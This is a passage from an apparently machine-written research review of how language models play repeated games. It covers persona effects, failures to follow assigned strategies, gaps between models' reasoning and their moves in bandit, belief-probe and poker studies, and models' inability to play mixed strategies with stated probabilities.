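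Phelps and Russell expected altruistic personas to behave roughly like unconditional cooperators, cooperative ones like tit-for-tat, and competitive ones like unconditional defectors. The table compares the personas' average cooperation rates with the rates these exact rules would produce against the same four partners. Tit-for-tat, for example, would cooperate in 16 of 24 rounds: six with each of the two partners who open with cooperation, one with the defector, and three with the partner who plays tit-for-tat but opens with defection.

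| Persona | Expected rule | Rate under the exact rule | Observed rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altruistic | Always cooperate | 100% | 67% |
| Cooperative | Tit-for-tat | 67% | 62% |
| None, or neutral | – | – | 56% |
| Selfish | Some cooperation, to exploit the partner later | – | 41% |
| Competitive | Always defect | 0% | 34% |

The personas rank in the expected order, but the altruistic and competitive ones played very differently from their rules. One reason may be that every prompt also said the goal was to earn as much money as possible, which conflicts with the altruistic role. The cooperative personas look closest to their rule, but their average could match it even if they weren't following it. They cooperated more with the tit-for-tat partner who opened with cooperation than with the one who opened with defection. But an exact tit-for-tat player would have cooperated three times with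 the partner who opened with defection and once with the partner who always defected, and the cooperative personas treated these two much alike. Phelps and Russell conclude that these personas were more forgiving than they had predicted.

Participants with no persona or a neutral one behaved much like the cooperative group, just as the neutral programs behaved much like the cooperative ones in the 2025 experiment. The same persona could also play differently across versions of the model. Altruistic personas in the two earlier versions cooperated less with uncooperative partners, while those in the latest version cooperated at least 75 percent of the time with everyone.

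Later experiments find that the effect of a persona depends on the model and can be the opposite of what the persona describes. Proverbio, Buscemi and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs effectively provide game-theoretic-based scenarios for cybersecurity?*, told models "You are cooperative" or "You are selfish" before a ten-round prisoner's dilemma, in five languages. Two selfish copies of Mistral Large received lower penalties than two cooperative copies, which means the selfish pair cooperated more. With Llama 3.1 405B, the cooperative pair tended to cooperate more.

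In *How Personas Can Influence Agents to Play Split or Steal*, Leon, Rodrigues and colleagues (2026) gave 20 detailed Portuguese characters to four small open models. The models talked with a partner run by GPT-4.1 mini and played 15 rounds of a game with the usual payoffs, in which "split" means cooperate and "steal" means defect. Phi-4 and Ministral 3B split in every round of most sessions, although about half the characters were self-interested or emotionally volatile. Two Gemma models varied their play more. Both sides split in about 74 percent of all rounds.

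The models may not have ignored every character, even though they split constantly. One character, Hugo, retaliates if betrayed, but the partner seldom stole from a player who split, so Hugo had little reason to retaliate. Larger models also respond to personality prompts. Leon and colleagues cite an experiment by Sakai and colleagues (2026) in which making a character agreeable could lead to cooperation in GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and GPT-5.

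### Why a model departs from an assigned rule

A persona is too vague for deviations from it to be counted exactly. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) instead spelled out tit-for-tat as a baseline for their training method. They told an untrained model to choose A in the first round and then "play exactly what the other agent played in the previous round". The model's play in the repeated prisoner's dilemma resembled tit-for-tat.

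The model given this instruction no longer cooperated robustly in two richer games, where the players divided items they valued differently. Copying one letter is easy, but in these games the model had to work out from the previous round's values whether the other player's proposal had been cooperative, and then calculate a cooperative proposal for the new values.

The wording of the rule may also partly explain the failure. In the second of these games, each player sends a message about a private hand, which determines how much the coins are worth to that player, and then proposes how many coins to keep. The prompt defined defecting as "lying about your hand and proposing all 10 coins for yourself". But Piche and colleagues observed that selfishly trained agents described their hands honestly and then asked for all the coins. Under a literal reading of the prompt, that is not defection,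 so a model that kept cooperating with such an agent would have followed its instructions.

A model that misunderstands its rule should make the same wrong move every time the same situation comes up, including the first. Proverbio and colleagues' result with Mistral may be an example, because their prompt told a story about two prisoners much like the one that may have confused Qwen3 235B in Huynh and colleagues' games. A researcher can test for this by asking the model before the match which move its rule requires after each possible outcome.

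If the model understands the rule but loses track of the history, it should answer those questions correctly and still make mistakes in the game. It should make fewer mistakes if the prompt states the other player's last move directly. It should also follow tit-for-tat better than the full grim trigger rule, because tit-for-tat needs only that last move, while grim trigger requires the model to find a single defection anywhere in the log.

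Drift is a model's gradual departure from a rule it first followed. It is easy to confuse with misreading a long log, because both get worse as the game goes on. Repeating the instruction should mainly reduce drift, while shortening the log should mainly reduce misreading. Phelps and Russell stated the persona once, at the start of a conversation, so it moved further back in the context each round. Proverbio and colleagues included it in every round's prompt.

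There is little evidence that models drift from an exact rule, and six rounds are too few to show much. Over ten rounds, Proverbio and colleagues found that GPT-4o began with relatively high cooperation and then defected more, while Llama and Mistral cooperated more as the game went on. But "cooperative" and "selfish" do not specify how to respond to a partner, so these changes could be normal reactions to the partner's moves. To detect drift, a researcher would need a rule like the one in Piche and colleagues' prompt, a game of perhaps a hundred rounds, and a deviation rate for each part of the game.

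### Instructions that fit several strategies

Suppose a user tells a model to "be fair but firm" in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Fairness suggests never defecting first, and firmness suggests answering a defection with a defection. At least three memory-one strategies do both. The table shows their moves against an opponent who defects only in round 3 and against one who defects in every round from round 3 on.

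| Strategy | Memory-one vector | One defection, in round 3 | Defection from round 3 on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | (1; 1, 0, 1, 0) | CCCDCCCCCC | CCCDDDDDDD |
| Grim trigger | (1; 1, 0, 0, 0) | CCCDDDDDDD | CCCDDDDDDD |
| Forgiver | (1; 1, 0, 1, 1) | CCCDCCCCCC | CCCDCDCDCD |

If the researcher takes "fair but firm" to mean tit-for-tat and the model plays grim trigger, the deviation rate is 60 percent against the first opponent and zero against the second. If the model plays Forgiver instead, the rates are zero and 30 percent. The model has not broken its instruction in either case. Its choice of strategy still matters to the people involved, because the opponent who defects once earns 29 points against tit-for-tat and only 11 against grim trigger.

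"Selfish" is no more precise. It could mean defecting in every round, but a player who cares only about points may earn more by cooperating with someone who retaliates. Phelps and Russell expected selfish personas to cooperate at times. They used several descriptions of each attitude, and in 2026 Willis and colleagues used four synonyms for each. This keeps a result from depending on one word, but it doesn't settle which strategy the words describe. Pal and colleagues' experiments with one-sentence instructions showed that small additions to a prompt can matter as much as the choice of word.

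Vague wording can create a gap between a stated strategy and actual play, but it can also hide one. Anwar and Georgalos identified 580 statements of a rule in the chats before their repeated games. Of these, 171 made cooperation depend on the other player's behavior without specifying how. Later play was fully consistent with these vague statements in 94 percent of games, compared with 90 percent for tit-for-tat and 80 percent for grim trigger. This may be partly because an unspecified condition rules out fewer moves.

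Some clearly worded policies still don't determine what a player should do. Glass had players submit strategies as short documents for a game in which one player either splits a sum equally or takes it all, after reading the other's document. Claude Opus 4.6 decided what each document prescribed. One strategy was to share if and only if the other player would share with it. When two players both use this rule, it is consistent with both sharing and with both taking. Claude chose sharing. Tit-for-tat avoids the problem because it specifies the opening move and bases each later move on one the other player has already made.

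## From reasoning to the move

A model that plays live has to work out each move from the log it receives. It must register what has happened, predict what the other player will do, decide which move is best, and output that move. Any of these steps can fail. In a prisoner's dilemma against an opponent who copies the model's last move, the model might miscount the opponent's defections, or count them correctly but believe that the opponent defects at random. It might recognize the copying, which makes cooperation worthwhile in a long game, and still decide to defect. Or it might decide to cooperate and then output the letter that stands for defection.

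Researchers use two overlapping terms for failures late in this chain. A knowing-doing gap is a failure to act on something the model knows, such as a value it has just calculated. A belief-action gap is a failure to choose the best move given the model's own beliefs about the opponent. Both terms cover cases where the model draws the wrong conclusion and cases where it draws the right one but makes a different move.

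### GPT-4 and the partner who took turns

An early example comes from *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models*, in which Akata and colleagues had GPT-4 play the Battle of the Sexes, a game where two players want to choose the same activity but prefer different ones. If both choose football, one player gets 10 points and the other 7. If both choose ballet, the payoffs are reversed, and if they choose differently, neither gets anything. People who play this game repeatedly often settle into taking turns, so the researchers wrote a partner program that alternated between the options, starting with the one GPT-4 preferred.

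GPT-4 chose its own preferred option in every round. It therefore matched its partner in only five of the ten rounds and earned 50 points, whereas matching the partner every time would have earned 85. The result held when the researchers renamed and reordered the options or changed the cover story to a cooking competition. When they altered the payoffs so that GPT-4 preferred the other option, it chose that one every time.

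GPT-4 insisted on its favorite in the tenth round, when it was the partner's turn to get its way, and earned nothing instead of 7 points. Insisting can be sensible in a repeated game if the partner eventually gives in, but the prompt had said that the game would last ten rounds, so there was no later play to influence.

To find out whether GPT-4 had missed its partner's alternating pattern, the researchers asked it to predict the partner's next move. It predicted the alternation correctly from round 5 onwards as a player, and from round 3 as an outside observer of the same kind of game. If GPT-4 had acted on its predictions from round 5, it would have earned 7 more points in each of rounds 6, 8 and 10.

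GPT-4 may have made these predictions only because it was asked to, so they don't prove that it had the right belief in mind when it chose its moves. In the original game it answered with a single letter, and nothing required it to think about the partner first. In a further experiment, Akata and colleagues asked GPT-4 to predict the partner's move before choosing its own, a method they call social chain-of-thought. It then began to alternate from round 5, the round in which its predictions had become accurate. GPT-4 could therefore give way to its partner, but did not do so until the prompt made it consider the partner's next move.

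Having GPT-4 predict the other player's move before choosing its own worked better when it was player 1. It matched a partner that alternated its choices in 80 percent of rounds as player 1 but only 30 percent as player 2, which is worse than the 50 percent it got by never changing its choice. The method helped overall when 195 people played against GPT-4. In the Battle of the Sexes, people coordinated with it more often and earned more when it predicted their moves first. In the prisoner's dilemma, joint cooperation rose slightly and people's scores did not change significantly.

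GPT-4 could also act on a belief that the prompt supplied. In a ten-round prisoner's dilemma, the researchers told it that the other player would defect once and otherwise cooperate. GPT-4 then defected in every round, which earns the most against an opponent who will cooperate regardless.

Later models differ widely in how well they coordinate. *FAIRGAME* (2025) includes repeated Battle of the Sexes games without the alternating program. By the end of these games, Claude 3.5 Sonnet coordinated almost perfectly and GPT-4o moderately well, but Llama 3.1 405B still rarely coordinated.

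### Correct values followed by greedy choices

*LLMs are Greedy Agents* (Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) measured the knowing-doing gap in the multi-armed bandit, a task with no opponent. The player repeatedly presses one of several buttons. Each button gives random rewards around its own average, which the player doesn't know. To do well, the player has to try enough buttons to find a good one and then mostly keep pressing it.

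A standard solution is the upper confidence bound (UCB) algorithm, which always presses the button with the highest value of

average reward so far + √(2 ln *t* / *n*),

where *t* is the number of the current round and *n* is how often the player has pressed that button. The second term is a bonus for buttons about which the player knows little. An untried button has *n* = 0 and thus an infinite value, so the algorithm tries every button once before it repeats any.

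The researchers asked Google's 2024 model Gemma 2 27B to write down the algorithm, calculate the value of every button, and act on the results. It played 64 games of 50 rounds. They scored "knowing" by recalculating the values and counting the model's reasoning as correct if it ranked the right button highest. They scored "doing" by calling a move optimal if the model pressed the right button, and greedy if it pressed the best button already tried when an untried one ranked higher.

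The reasoning was correct in 87 percent of cases. Even then, the model made the greedy choice 58 percent of the time and the optimal choice only 21 percent of the time. (Other passages of the paper put correct reasoning at 89 percent and greedy choices at 64 percent.)

In one reply that the researchers print, the model, which had pressed only the blue and green buttons, correctly wrote that all the others had infinite values. It then stated that green had the highest value and pressed green. The move matches the stated conclusion, so the mistake in this example is in the conclusion, which contradicts the values just above it. The scoring can't show how many other failures were of this kind, because it compares the calculated values directly with the move and skips the conclusion.

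The scoring is also lenient about what counts as knowing. In the same reply, the model gave blue a value of 1.17, although the formula it had written gives about 1.58. Such errors don't affect the score as long as the right button gets the highest value. In the early rounds, the model can identify that button just by noting that some buttons are untried.

Schmied and colleagues then used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results so that it repeats the reasoning that led to them. They trained the smaller 2B and 9B versions of Gemma 2, and both then lost less reward compared with the best possible play. In games with ten buttons, the share of buttons that the 2B model tried also rose by 12 percentage points. The researchers conclude that training narrows the knowing-doing gap, but their scores for knowing and doing come from the 27B model, which did not have this training.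 The results therefore show that the trained models chose better overall, but not that they acted more often on values they had calculated correctly.

A simpler change helped the 27B model without any training. When the researchers made it try every button once at the start, it performed almost as well as the UCB algorithm. The model could evidently choose well among options it had tried, but it struggled mainly with giving up a known reward to learn about an unknown one. A repeated game can involve the same choice, because a player who never returns to cooperation after a defection never finds out whether the opponent would have cooperated too.

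### What a model's internal state contains about an opponent

A model that answers with a single letter leaves no calculation to check. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) therefore looked for beliefs inside Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and OpenAI's gpt-oss 20B. In their main game, two players choose between actions A and B, with random payoffs between 0 and 10. The prompt gave the model the payoffs and a log of up to 30 simulated rounds, in which the opponent chose A with a fixed, undisclosed probability.

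The researchers measured the model's beliefs in two ways. For the verbal belief, they asked the model how likely the opponent was to take each action. For the internal belief, they used a linear probe, a formula that takes a weighted sum of the numbers inside the network. They trained the probe to estimate the opponent's true probabilities from the network's state just before the model output its letter, and tested it on games not used in training.

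Internal beliefs were more accurate than verbal ones in four of five tests, which also covered a simplified poker and a word game with a hidden impostor. So a model's answer to a question about its opponent can be a poor guide to the information it has. However, a linear formula applied directly to the log estimated the opponent's odds of playing A nearly as well as the probe did. Those odds are close to a simple count of past moves, so the probe, rather than the model, may have done some of the counting. The evidence that the model had computed the answer is stronger for harder questions, such as which of two known types the opponent was. There the probe did much better than the formula, which did no better than chance.

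The link from observations to beliefs also weakened as games went on. Under Bayes' rule, each new move should shift a player's belief by an amount that depends on how likely the move is for each type of opponent. Sobotka and colleagues calculated these ideal shifts and correlated them with the actual changes in the models' internal beliefs. By round 10, the correlation had fallen to less than half its initial value. In Llama, the changes became too small rather than going in the wrong direction. A model that under-reacts could keep treating an opponent as cooperative for some time after the opponent starts to defect.

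### Acting on the belief

To measure the belief-action gap, the researchers calculated the best response to each belief. If *b*(*a*′) is the believed probability that the opponent plays *a*′, and *u*(*a*, *a*′) is the model's payoff from playing *a* against it, the best response is the action *a* with the highest value of

Σ over *a*′ of *b*(*a*′) · *u*(*a*, *a*′).

Suppose the model believes that the opponent will play A with probability 0.7. Playing A earns 2 points against A and 9 against B, while playing B earns 6 against A and 3 against B. The expected payoff is 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 9 = 4.1 for A and 0.7 × 6 + 0.3 × 3 = 5.1 for B, so the best response is B.

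In about 95 percent of games, the best response to the model's internal belief would have earned more than the model's own play. This percentage makes the gap look larger than it is, because the researchers compared the best response with the model's probabilities for both letters, so any probability on the worse letter counts as a loss. In the example, a model that plays B nine times out of ten has an expected score of 5.0 points instead of 5.1, and its game would still count toward the 95 percent.

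Llama's play covered only 34 percent of the distance between choosing at random and choosing perfectly, while the best response to its internal belief would have covered about 97 percent. The researchers found the same pattern with verbal beliefs, so the gap does not depend on the probe. It also remained when they used only the model's most likely letter.

Some of this loss may have little to do with beliefs. When payoffs are random, in about a quarter of games A earns more than B whatever the opponent does, and in another quarter B earns more than A. In these games, the best response is the same for every possible belief. The prompt that Sobotka and colleagues print shows such a game: B earns the model 9.6 or 7.9 points, and A earns 4.2 or 4.4. A model that chooses A there has failed to compare the payoffs, whatever it knows about its opponent.

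The measure also evaluates each round separately. This is appropriate for these opponents, whose odds never changed, but the prompt told the models that players might adapt. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma it would be misleading, because defection is the best response to any belief about the next move alone. A model that cooperated with a tit-for-tat player to keep the cooperation going would appear to show a belief-action gap in every round. A fair test in that game would use the model's beliefs about the opponent's whole strategy to calculate the best response over the remaining rounds.

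The researchers also tested whether the model's internal beliefs influence its moves. They added the probe's weights to the network's internal state to push the model towards a different belief about its opponent. In about 70 percent of trials, this brought the model's odds of choosing each move closer to what they would have been against an opponent who matched that belief. Chance would give 50 percent, so the beliefs have a weak effect on the model's choice.

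Writing the internal belief into the prompt changed the models' play much more, but did not consistently earn them more points. The models responded to the stated belief without reliably working out which move was best given that belief. Giving a model a good estimate of its opponent's strategy is therefore a limited remedy if the model must still work out the move itself.

### A preference for a letter

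Some of the lost points came from a bias towards particular action labels. Llama often gave A a probability above 0.9 when it was the best response to the model's internal belief, but the probability it gave B when B was the best response was much lower and varied widely. When the researchers swapped the labels, the extra probability stayed with the letter A rather than the option listed first. Stating the belief in the prompt made the choices more balanced.

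Swapping the labels in half of the matches reveals such a bias only if the researcher analyzes the two halves separately, because averaging them hides it. If a model plays perfect tit-for-tat under one labeling and always cooperates under the other, the average wrongly suggests that it follows a single rule halfway between the two.

### Newer models and larger games

Sobotka and colleagues could not inspect the internals of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini, but they could ask it to state its beliefs. In games with two actions, its play nearly matched those beliefs: responding optimally to them would have raised its expected payoff in only 8.5 percent of 300 trials. In games with three actions, the figure rose to 28.1 percent.

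Part of this increase may arise because a player's belief about the opponent matters more often in larger games. In half of random games with two actions per player, one of a player's actions is best whatever the opponent does, as calculated above. With three actions each, this is true in only one game in nine. If every failure occurred in a game where the belief mattered, GPT-5.4 mini would have failed in about 17 percent of those games with two actions and 32 percent with three. Its failure rate would then roughly double in the larger games rather than triple.

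GPT-5.4 mini answered without reasoning first and had its own letter bias, towards B. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which reasoned in writing first, mostly showed no letter bias. Their stated beliefs were also more accurate in almost all tests, and their belief updates deteriorated more slowly. In the reasoning the researchers read, Claude stated its belief about the opponent before choosing, much as GPT-4 did under social chain-of-thought. The payoff comparison covered only GPT-5.4 mini, so it doesn't show how many points the two reasoning models still gave up.

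### Poker players who follow their conclusions

When a model writes out its reasoning, researchers can check the step from reasoning to conclusion separately from the step from conclusion to move. Wang (2026) did this with simulated Texas Hold'em poker in *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*. The models were Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek-Reasoner, and four copies of the same model played at each table.

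To compare the models' conclusions with their moves, Wang asked them to reason, write their decision on a separate line with a fixed label, and then give the action in a format the program could read. The labeled decision differed from the action in 0.7 percent of cases for Claude, 1.8 for Gemini and 1.4 for DeepSeek. The DeepSeek figure covers only the 62 percent of replies that included the label.

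Without the labels, the models' moves would have seemed to contradict their reasoning much more often. Wang also used a program to infer the decision from phrases such as "should raise" in the reasoning. This gave mismatch rates of 26 percent for Claude and 22 percent for Gemini. The program treated the last such phrase as the decision, but players often mention an option to reject it. A researcher who infers stated strategies from a model's prose in a repeated game could make the same error.

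Wang examined the step from reasoning to conclusion with a simple rule based on two numbers. Equity is the player's estimated chance of winning the hand. Pot odds are the cost of staying in, divided by the pot including that payment. For example, a player who must pay 10 to stay in for a pot of 50 has pot odds of 10/60, or 0.167. The rule was to fold if equity is below the pot odds, raise if it exceeds them by more than 0.05, and otherwise call, which means paying to stay in without raising. The model had to write down both numbers, restate the rule and give its decision.

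In 62 percent of cases, Claude made the decision that Wang had calculated from simulated hands. Of the errors that Wang could classify, 38 percent came from a bad estimate of equity and 29 percent were close calls. In the remaining 33 percent, Claude had reasonable numbers and the right rule but drew a conclusion that did not follow from them. In one case, it estimated its equity at 0.42 with pot odds of 0.167 and restated the rule, under which it clearly should have raised. It then decided to call because the hand had only "marginal strength". Claude made this kind of error in 11.3 percent of all its decisions, but DeepSeek did so in only 3.1 percent.

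Of Claude's departures from the rule, 99.5 percent were in the cautious direction, which Wang attributes to hedging. When prompted to apply the rule mechanically and add no qualifications, Claude departed from it in 6.8 percent of decisions, down from 13.9 percent, so it was able to apply the rule more often than it did by default.

The rule may also have contributed to the one-sided pattern. When a player can stay in for free, the pot odds are zero, and the rule requires a raise with any hand that has more than a 5 percent chance of winning. A model with some knowledge of poker has good reason to be more cautious. Whenever the rule requires a raise, every departure from it is also cautious, so the 99.5 percent figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often the rule required one. Claude was still inconsistent, since it had just restated the rule it broke, but these points suggest that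 it may have been replacing an unsuitable rule with its own judgment rather than failing at arithmetic or acting on general risk aversion.

In a separate comparison, Wang put a similar rule into the prompt and asked for an action without written reasoning. None of the three models followed the rule reliably better than with other prompts, and Gemini did worst with it. In poker, at least, putting the rule in the prompt did not ensure that a model would follow it.

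### Whether the findings conflict

The bandit and belief studies found large gaps between models' knowledge and their actions, while the poker study found that models' actions almost always matched their decisions. The table shows which steps from reasoning to move each study compared.

| Study | What the researchers compared with what | Links covered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Akata and colleagues | Predictions from separate prompts with moves | Belief to move | GPT-4 predicted the partner's alternation but did not adapt to it |
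| Schmied and colleagues | Calculated values with moves | Reasoning to move | Optimal move in 21% of cases with correct values |
| Sobotka and colleagues | Internal or verbal beliefs with moves | Belief to move | Open models lost points in about 95% of games |
| Wang | Stated numbers and rule with labeled decisions | Reasoning to conclusion | Claude broke its own rule in 11.3% of decisions, DeepSeek in 3.1% |
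| Wang | Labeled decisions with moves | Conclusion to move | Mismatch in 0.7% to 1.8% of cases |

The findings are mostly compatible. In the poker study, models reliably made the move they had settled on in writing, but the models in the main belief experiments never wrote a conclusion. In the bandit task they could write one, but the researchers did not score it, and in the printed example it matched the move. None of these studies shows a model frequently deciding on one move in writing and then making another. Models seem to fail earlier, when they have to turn what they know into a decision.

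Other measures also combine the two steps. *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?* (2026) uses a language model to rate how well a player's reasoning supports its action, on a scale from 0 to 2. A low score could mean that the player reached a sensible conclusion but didn't act on it, or that it argued for one action but concluded in favor of another. A clearer output format might help with the first problem, while the second calls for better reasoning.

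The studies differ somewhat on how much written reasoning helps. It improved GPT-4's coordination and largely removed the letter bias in newer models, but Gemma and Claude both wrote out correct premises and then drew the wrong conclusion. The difficulty of the last step may explain part of the difference. Once GPT-4 had predicted its partner's choice, it only had to choose the same option. In the Gemma and Claude tasks, the correct inference went against something that seemed sensible, such as pressing a button that had given high rewards or being careful with a mediocre hand. If this explanation is right, a model in a repeated game should easily conclude that it should cooperate with a cooperator, but have more trouble with a rule that requires it to keep punishing an opponent who has apologized.

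The near-perfect match between conclusion and move in poker also has a narrow scope. The labeled decision came immediately before the action, so the model had little to do except repeat a word. A strategy for a repeated game often requires a decision to hold for longer. For example, a model might decide in round 4 to punish a defection for two rounds and then cooperate again. In round 6, it can follow that decision only if the prompt still contains it or if the model reaches the same decision again from the log. (A decision that the model announces to an opponent raises the further possibility that it never intended to keep to it.)

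### Rationales in the repeated prisoner's dilemma

The tournaments run by Payne and Alloui-Cros provide the largest collection of reasoning from a repeated game, with 31,949 rationales, each followed by a move. The players were small or mid-sized models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, such as GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Versions of Gemini 1.5 Flash and Claude 3 Haiku, which also played in some of the tournaments, coded a random tenth of the rationales for whether each one mentioned the length of the game and whether it hypothesized about the opponent. The two coders agreed well (a Cohen's kappa of 0.79, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance).

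Payne and Alloui-Cros argue that this reasoning contributes to the models' decisions. The models often discussed how soon the match might end and what kind of opponent they faced, and Gemini's play changed accordingly. It cooperated in 85 percent of rounds when the match had a 10 percent chance of ending after each round, 77 percent when the chance was 25 percent, and 2 percent when it was 75 percent. At the same three probabilities, GPT-4o mini cooperated in 88, 87 and 96 percent of rounds, so it was slightly more cooperative in the shortest games, where defection is most advantageous.

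Gemini's adjustment fits their argument, but it could also have happened without the rationales. The prompt stated the chance of the match ending, and that number could have influenced the text and the move separately. Coding the topics of a rationale doesn't show whether it led to the move, because a rationale can discuss the length of the game and the opponent and still argue for a different move from the one that follows. GPT-4o mini's cooperation in very short games could therefore reflect a mistaken argument for cooperating, or a sound argument for defecting that the model did not act on. To tell these apart, researchers would need to code which move each rationale supports.

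One rationale that the paper prints comes from a match between Gemini and generous tit-for-tat that had a 25 percent chance of ending after each round. Before the fourth move, Gemini wrote that the opponent had defected twice and cooperated once, that the opponent would probably defect again, and that it should maximize its own short-term points. It then defected.

The count was correct and the move matched the conclusion, but Gemini treated a partner that was responding to its moves as one that simply tended to defect. Generous tit-for-tat never defects first, so its two defections, in rounds 2 and 3, must have been replies to Gemini's own defections in rounds 1 and 2, which the rationale does not mention.

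That mistake substantially lowered Gemini's expected score. If Gemini had also defected in round 3, the opponent would have had only a 10 percent chance of forgiving it in round 4. Cooperating from then on would have earned an average of 0.3 points in that round and 3 in each later round, for a total of 9.3 with an average of three more rounds after that. Defecting from then on would have earned 1.4 points per round, or 5.6 in total. If Gemini had instead cooperated in round 3, cooperating from round 4 on would have earned 12 points, and defecting would have earned 9.2.

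Comparing only the rationale with the move would have revealed no problem here. But if Gemini had described itself as reciprocating cooperation, its play would have contradicted that description from the first round, and its rationale would have been that the opponent was to blame.

Researchers can test whether a rationale influences the move by changing the rationale and seeing whether the move changes too. Wang cites experiments by Lanham and colleagues (2023) that did this with written reasoning by cutting it short, rewording it or inserting mistakes. In the prisoner's dilemma, a researcher could keep the prompt and log the same, replace Gemini's claim about the opponent with "the opponent has copied each of my moves", and let the model continue. If it still defected, the researcher could ask it to write a conclusion before the move. If the model concluded that it should cooperate but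 then defected, the failure would be in the step from conclusion to move. If it concluded that it should defect, either it had not drawn the right inference from the corrected belief or the belief had played no part in its decision.

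## Strategies that require chance

In the poker study, models that wrote down a decision nearly always made the matching move. But some strategies, which game theorists call mixed strategies, specify probabilities rather than a particular move, such as defecting with a probability of 90 percent. A model that states a mixed strategy correctly must still choose its moves unpredictably, with the stated probabilities.

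### Why some strategies need chance

In matching pennies, the standard example, two players choose heads or tails at the same time. One player, the matcher, wins a point from the other if the choices match and loses a point if they differ. An opponent who can predict a player's choice wins every round, so neither player can safely choose the same side every time.

Suppose the matcher plays heads with probability *p*. An opponent who chooses heads loses a point with probability *p* and wins one otherwise, for an average of

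(1 − *p*) − *p* = 1 − 2*p*.

Choosing tails earns the opponent 2*p* − 1, the negative of the payoff from heads. If *p* is above 1/2, the opponent can profit from tails, and if it is below 1/2, from heads. Both choices earn zero only when *p* = 1/2. The same argument applies to the other player, so in equilibrium both players choose heads and tails with equal probability. Each player's odds must leave the opponent indifferent, so they depend on the opponent's payoffs, not the player's own.

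In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, if one of two tit-for-tat players defects by mistake, the two take turns retaliating. Payne and Alloui-Cros point out that generous tit-for-tat, which forgives some defections at random, can break this cycle. Their forgiveness rate is 10 percent, which *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* also uses for a fixed opponent. At that rate, the players retaliate an average of nine times before one forgives. If both players state this rule but never forgive, the retaliation continues until the match ends or one of them makes another mistake.

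### Stating the odds and playing them

*Large Language Models Playing Mixed Strategy Nash Equilibrium Games* (Silva, 2024) reports an early test of the open model Mistral v0.3. When asked for the equilibrium of matching pennies, the model correctly answered that each player should choose heads half the time, but it then played heads in 77.9 percent of 1,000 separate runs. Telling it to play the equilibrium raised the share to 81.6 percent. *Playing games with Large language models* (Vidler and Walsh, 2025) reports a similar result in rock-paper-scissors, where adding the word "randomly" to the prompt raised GPT-4o mini's share of rock from 75 to 90 percent.

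When Silva asked Mistral to make its choice in Python, it wrote a program that picks heads or tails with equal probability, which is the equilibrium strategy. But it wrote essentially the same program for a modified game in which the opponent won 7 points, instead of 1, if both chose heads. Running that program would have made the choice random, but with the wrong probabilities for the modified game. If the model plays heads with probability *q*, the opponent is indifferent when 7*q* − (1 − *q*) = (1 − *q*) − *q*, so *q* should have been 1/5.

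Guo, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Randomness*, found the same gap in 20 models. All of them gave the correct probability for each move in rock-paper-scissors, one third, but then played some moves more often than others. The skew remained when the researchers replaced the names of the moves with meaningless strings, so it did not come only from associations with words like "rock".

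Yang and Zhang (2025), in *Failure to Mix*, tested randomization without a game. They asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to answer "1" with a stated probability and "0" otherwise, and made 100 independent requests at each of a range of probabilities from 0 to 100 percent. The share of "1" answers stayed near zero below 50 percent and jumped to nearly 100 percent above it, instead of rising in line with the stated probability. At 45 percent, the model answered "1" only twice in 100 requests. Raising the temperature to its maximum made almost no difference, and seven other models showed the same jump between 45 and 55 percent.

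The step overrode even strong preferences for particular words. Gemini chose "sun" over "moon" almost every time when the prompt gave them even odds, but never chose "sun" when the prompt lowered its probability to 49 percent.

Yang and Zhang also used an asymmetric version of matching pennies, in which the matcher stakes $1.50 on heads and $1 on tails. If the matcher plays heads with probability *p*, the opponent is indifferent when 1.5*p* = 1 − *p*, so the matcher should play heads 40 percent of the time. The models derived the right mix but did not play it. As the correct odds varied, the play of Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 again changed in a step rather than gradually. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 did not show this step, but their play was also incorrect. When the researchers recast a similar game as a contest between a startup and an established company, the models were much less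 likely to look for a mix and instead tried to outguess the opponent.

Newer reasoning models have the same problem. In *Do Language Models Mix?*, Foster (2026) tested Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and three open models, all of which reasoned before answering. When the prompt said to choose an option with a probability of 10 percent, Haiku, Luna and Gemini never chose it in 120 trials each. Across all the unequal odds tested, Haiku and Gemini always chose the likelier option. Luna chose the less likely one in 6 of 960 trials, but would have chosen it about 166 times if it had followed the odds. None of the three is its maker's strongest model, so larger ones may do better.

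Foster also had the models play another asymmetric matching pennies game and read a sample of their reasoning. In every sampled reply from Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.8 27B, the model calculated the equilibrium mix and then argued for a single action. In one, Gemma wrote that it would be flipping a coin in equilibrium, then added, "But since I have to pick one".

In a game played once against an opponent who plays the equilibrium mix, both actions earn the same on average, so choosing either one is a best response and shows no belief-action gap. The choice lowers the player's payoff when an opponent can predict it, as in a repeated game or when many people use the same model.

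### Why random sampling of text is not enough

A language model's answer is drawn at random from the probabilities the model gives its possible answers, so the draw follows the stated odds only if those probabilities match them. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, checked this in GPT-4o, a model from 2024. When they asked it to answer A with 70 percent probability and B with 30 percent, it answered A in all 200 calls. When they asked it to describe the distribution in a single answer, it gave 70 and 30 percent.

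On some of the tasks tested, the log ratio of the probabilities of the two most likely answers exceeded 14, so one answer was more than a million times as likely as the other. Sampling at temperature T divides this log ratio by T. A 70/30 split needs a log ratio of ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85, so the temperature would have to be above 16.5, while the highest setting available was 2.

Jang and colleagues link the problem to the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. In OLMo 2, an open model whose developers released every stage of its training, the distance between requested and actual odds, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.24 before this training to 0.44 after its last stage.

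Making up a random number while reasoning doesn't help a model randomize its moves, because that number is biased too. When asked for a random number from 1 to 10, GPT-4o picked 7 in 97 percent of calls. If it forgave a defection only when it picked 1, it would almost never forgive, and if it forgave only when it picked 7, it almost always would.

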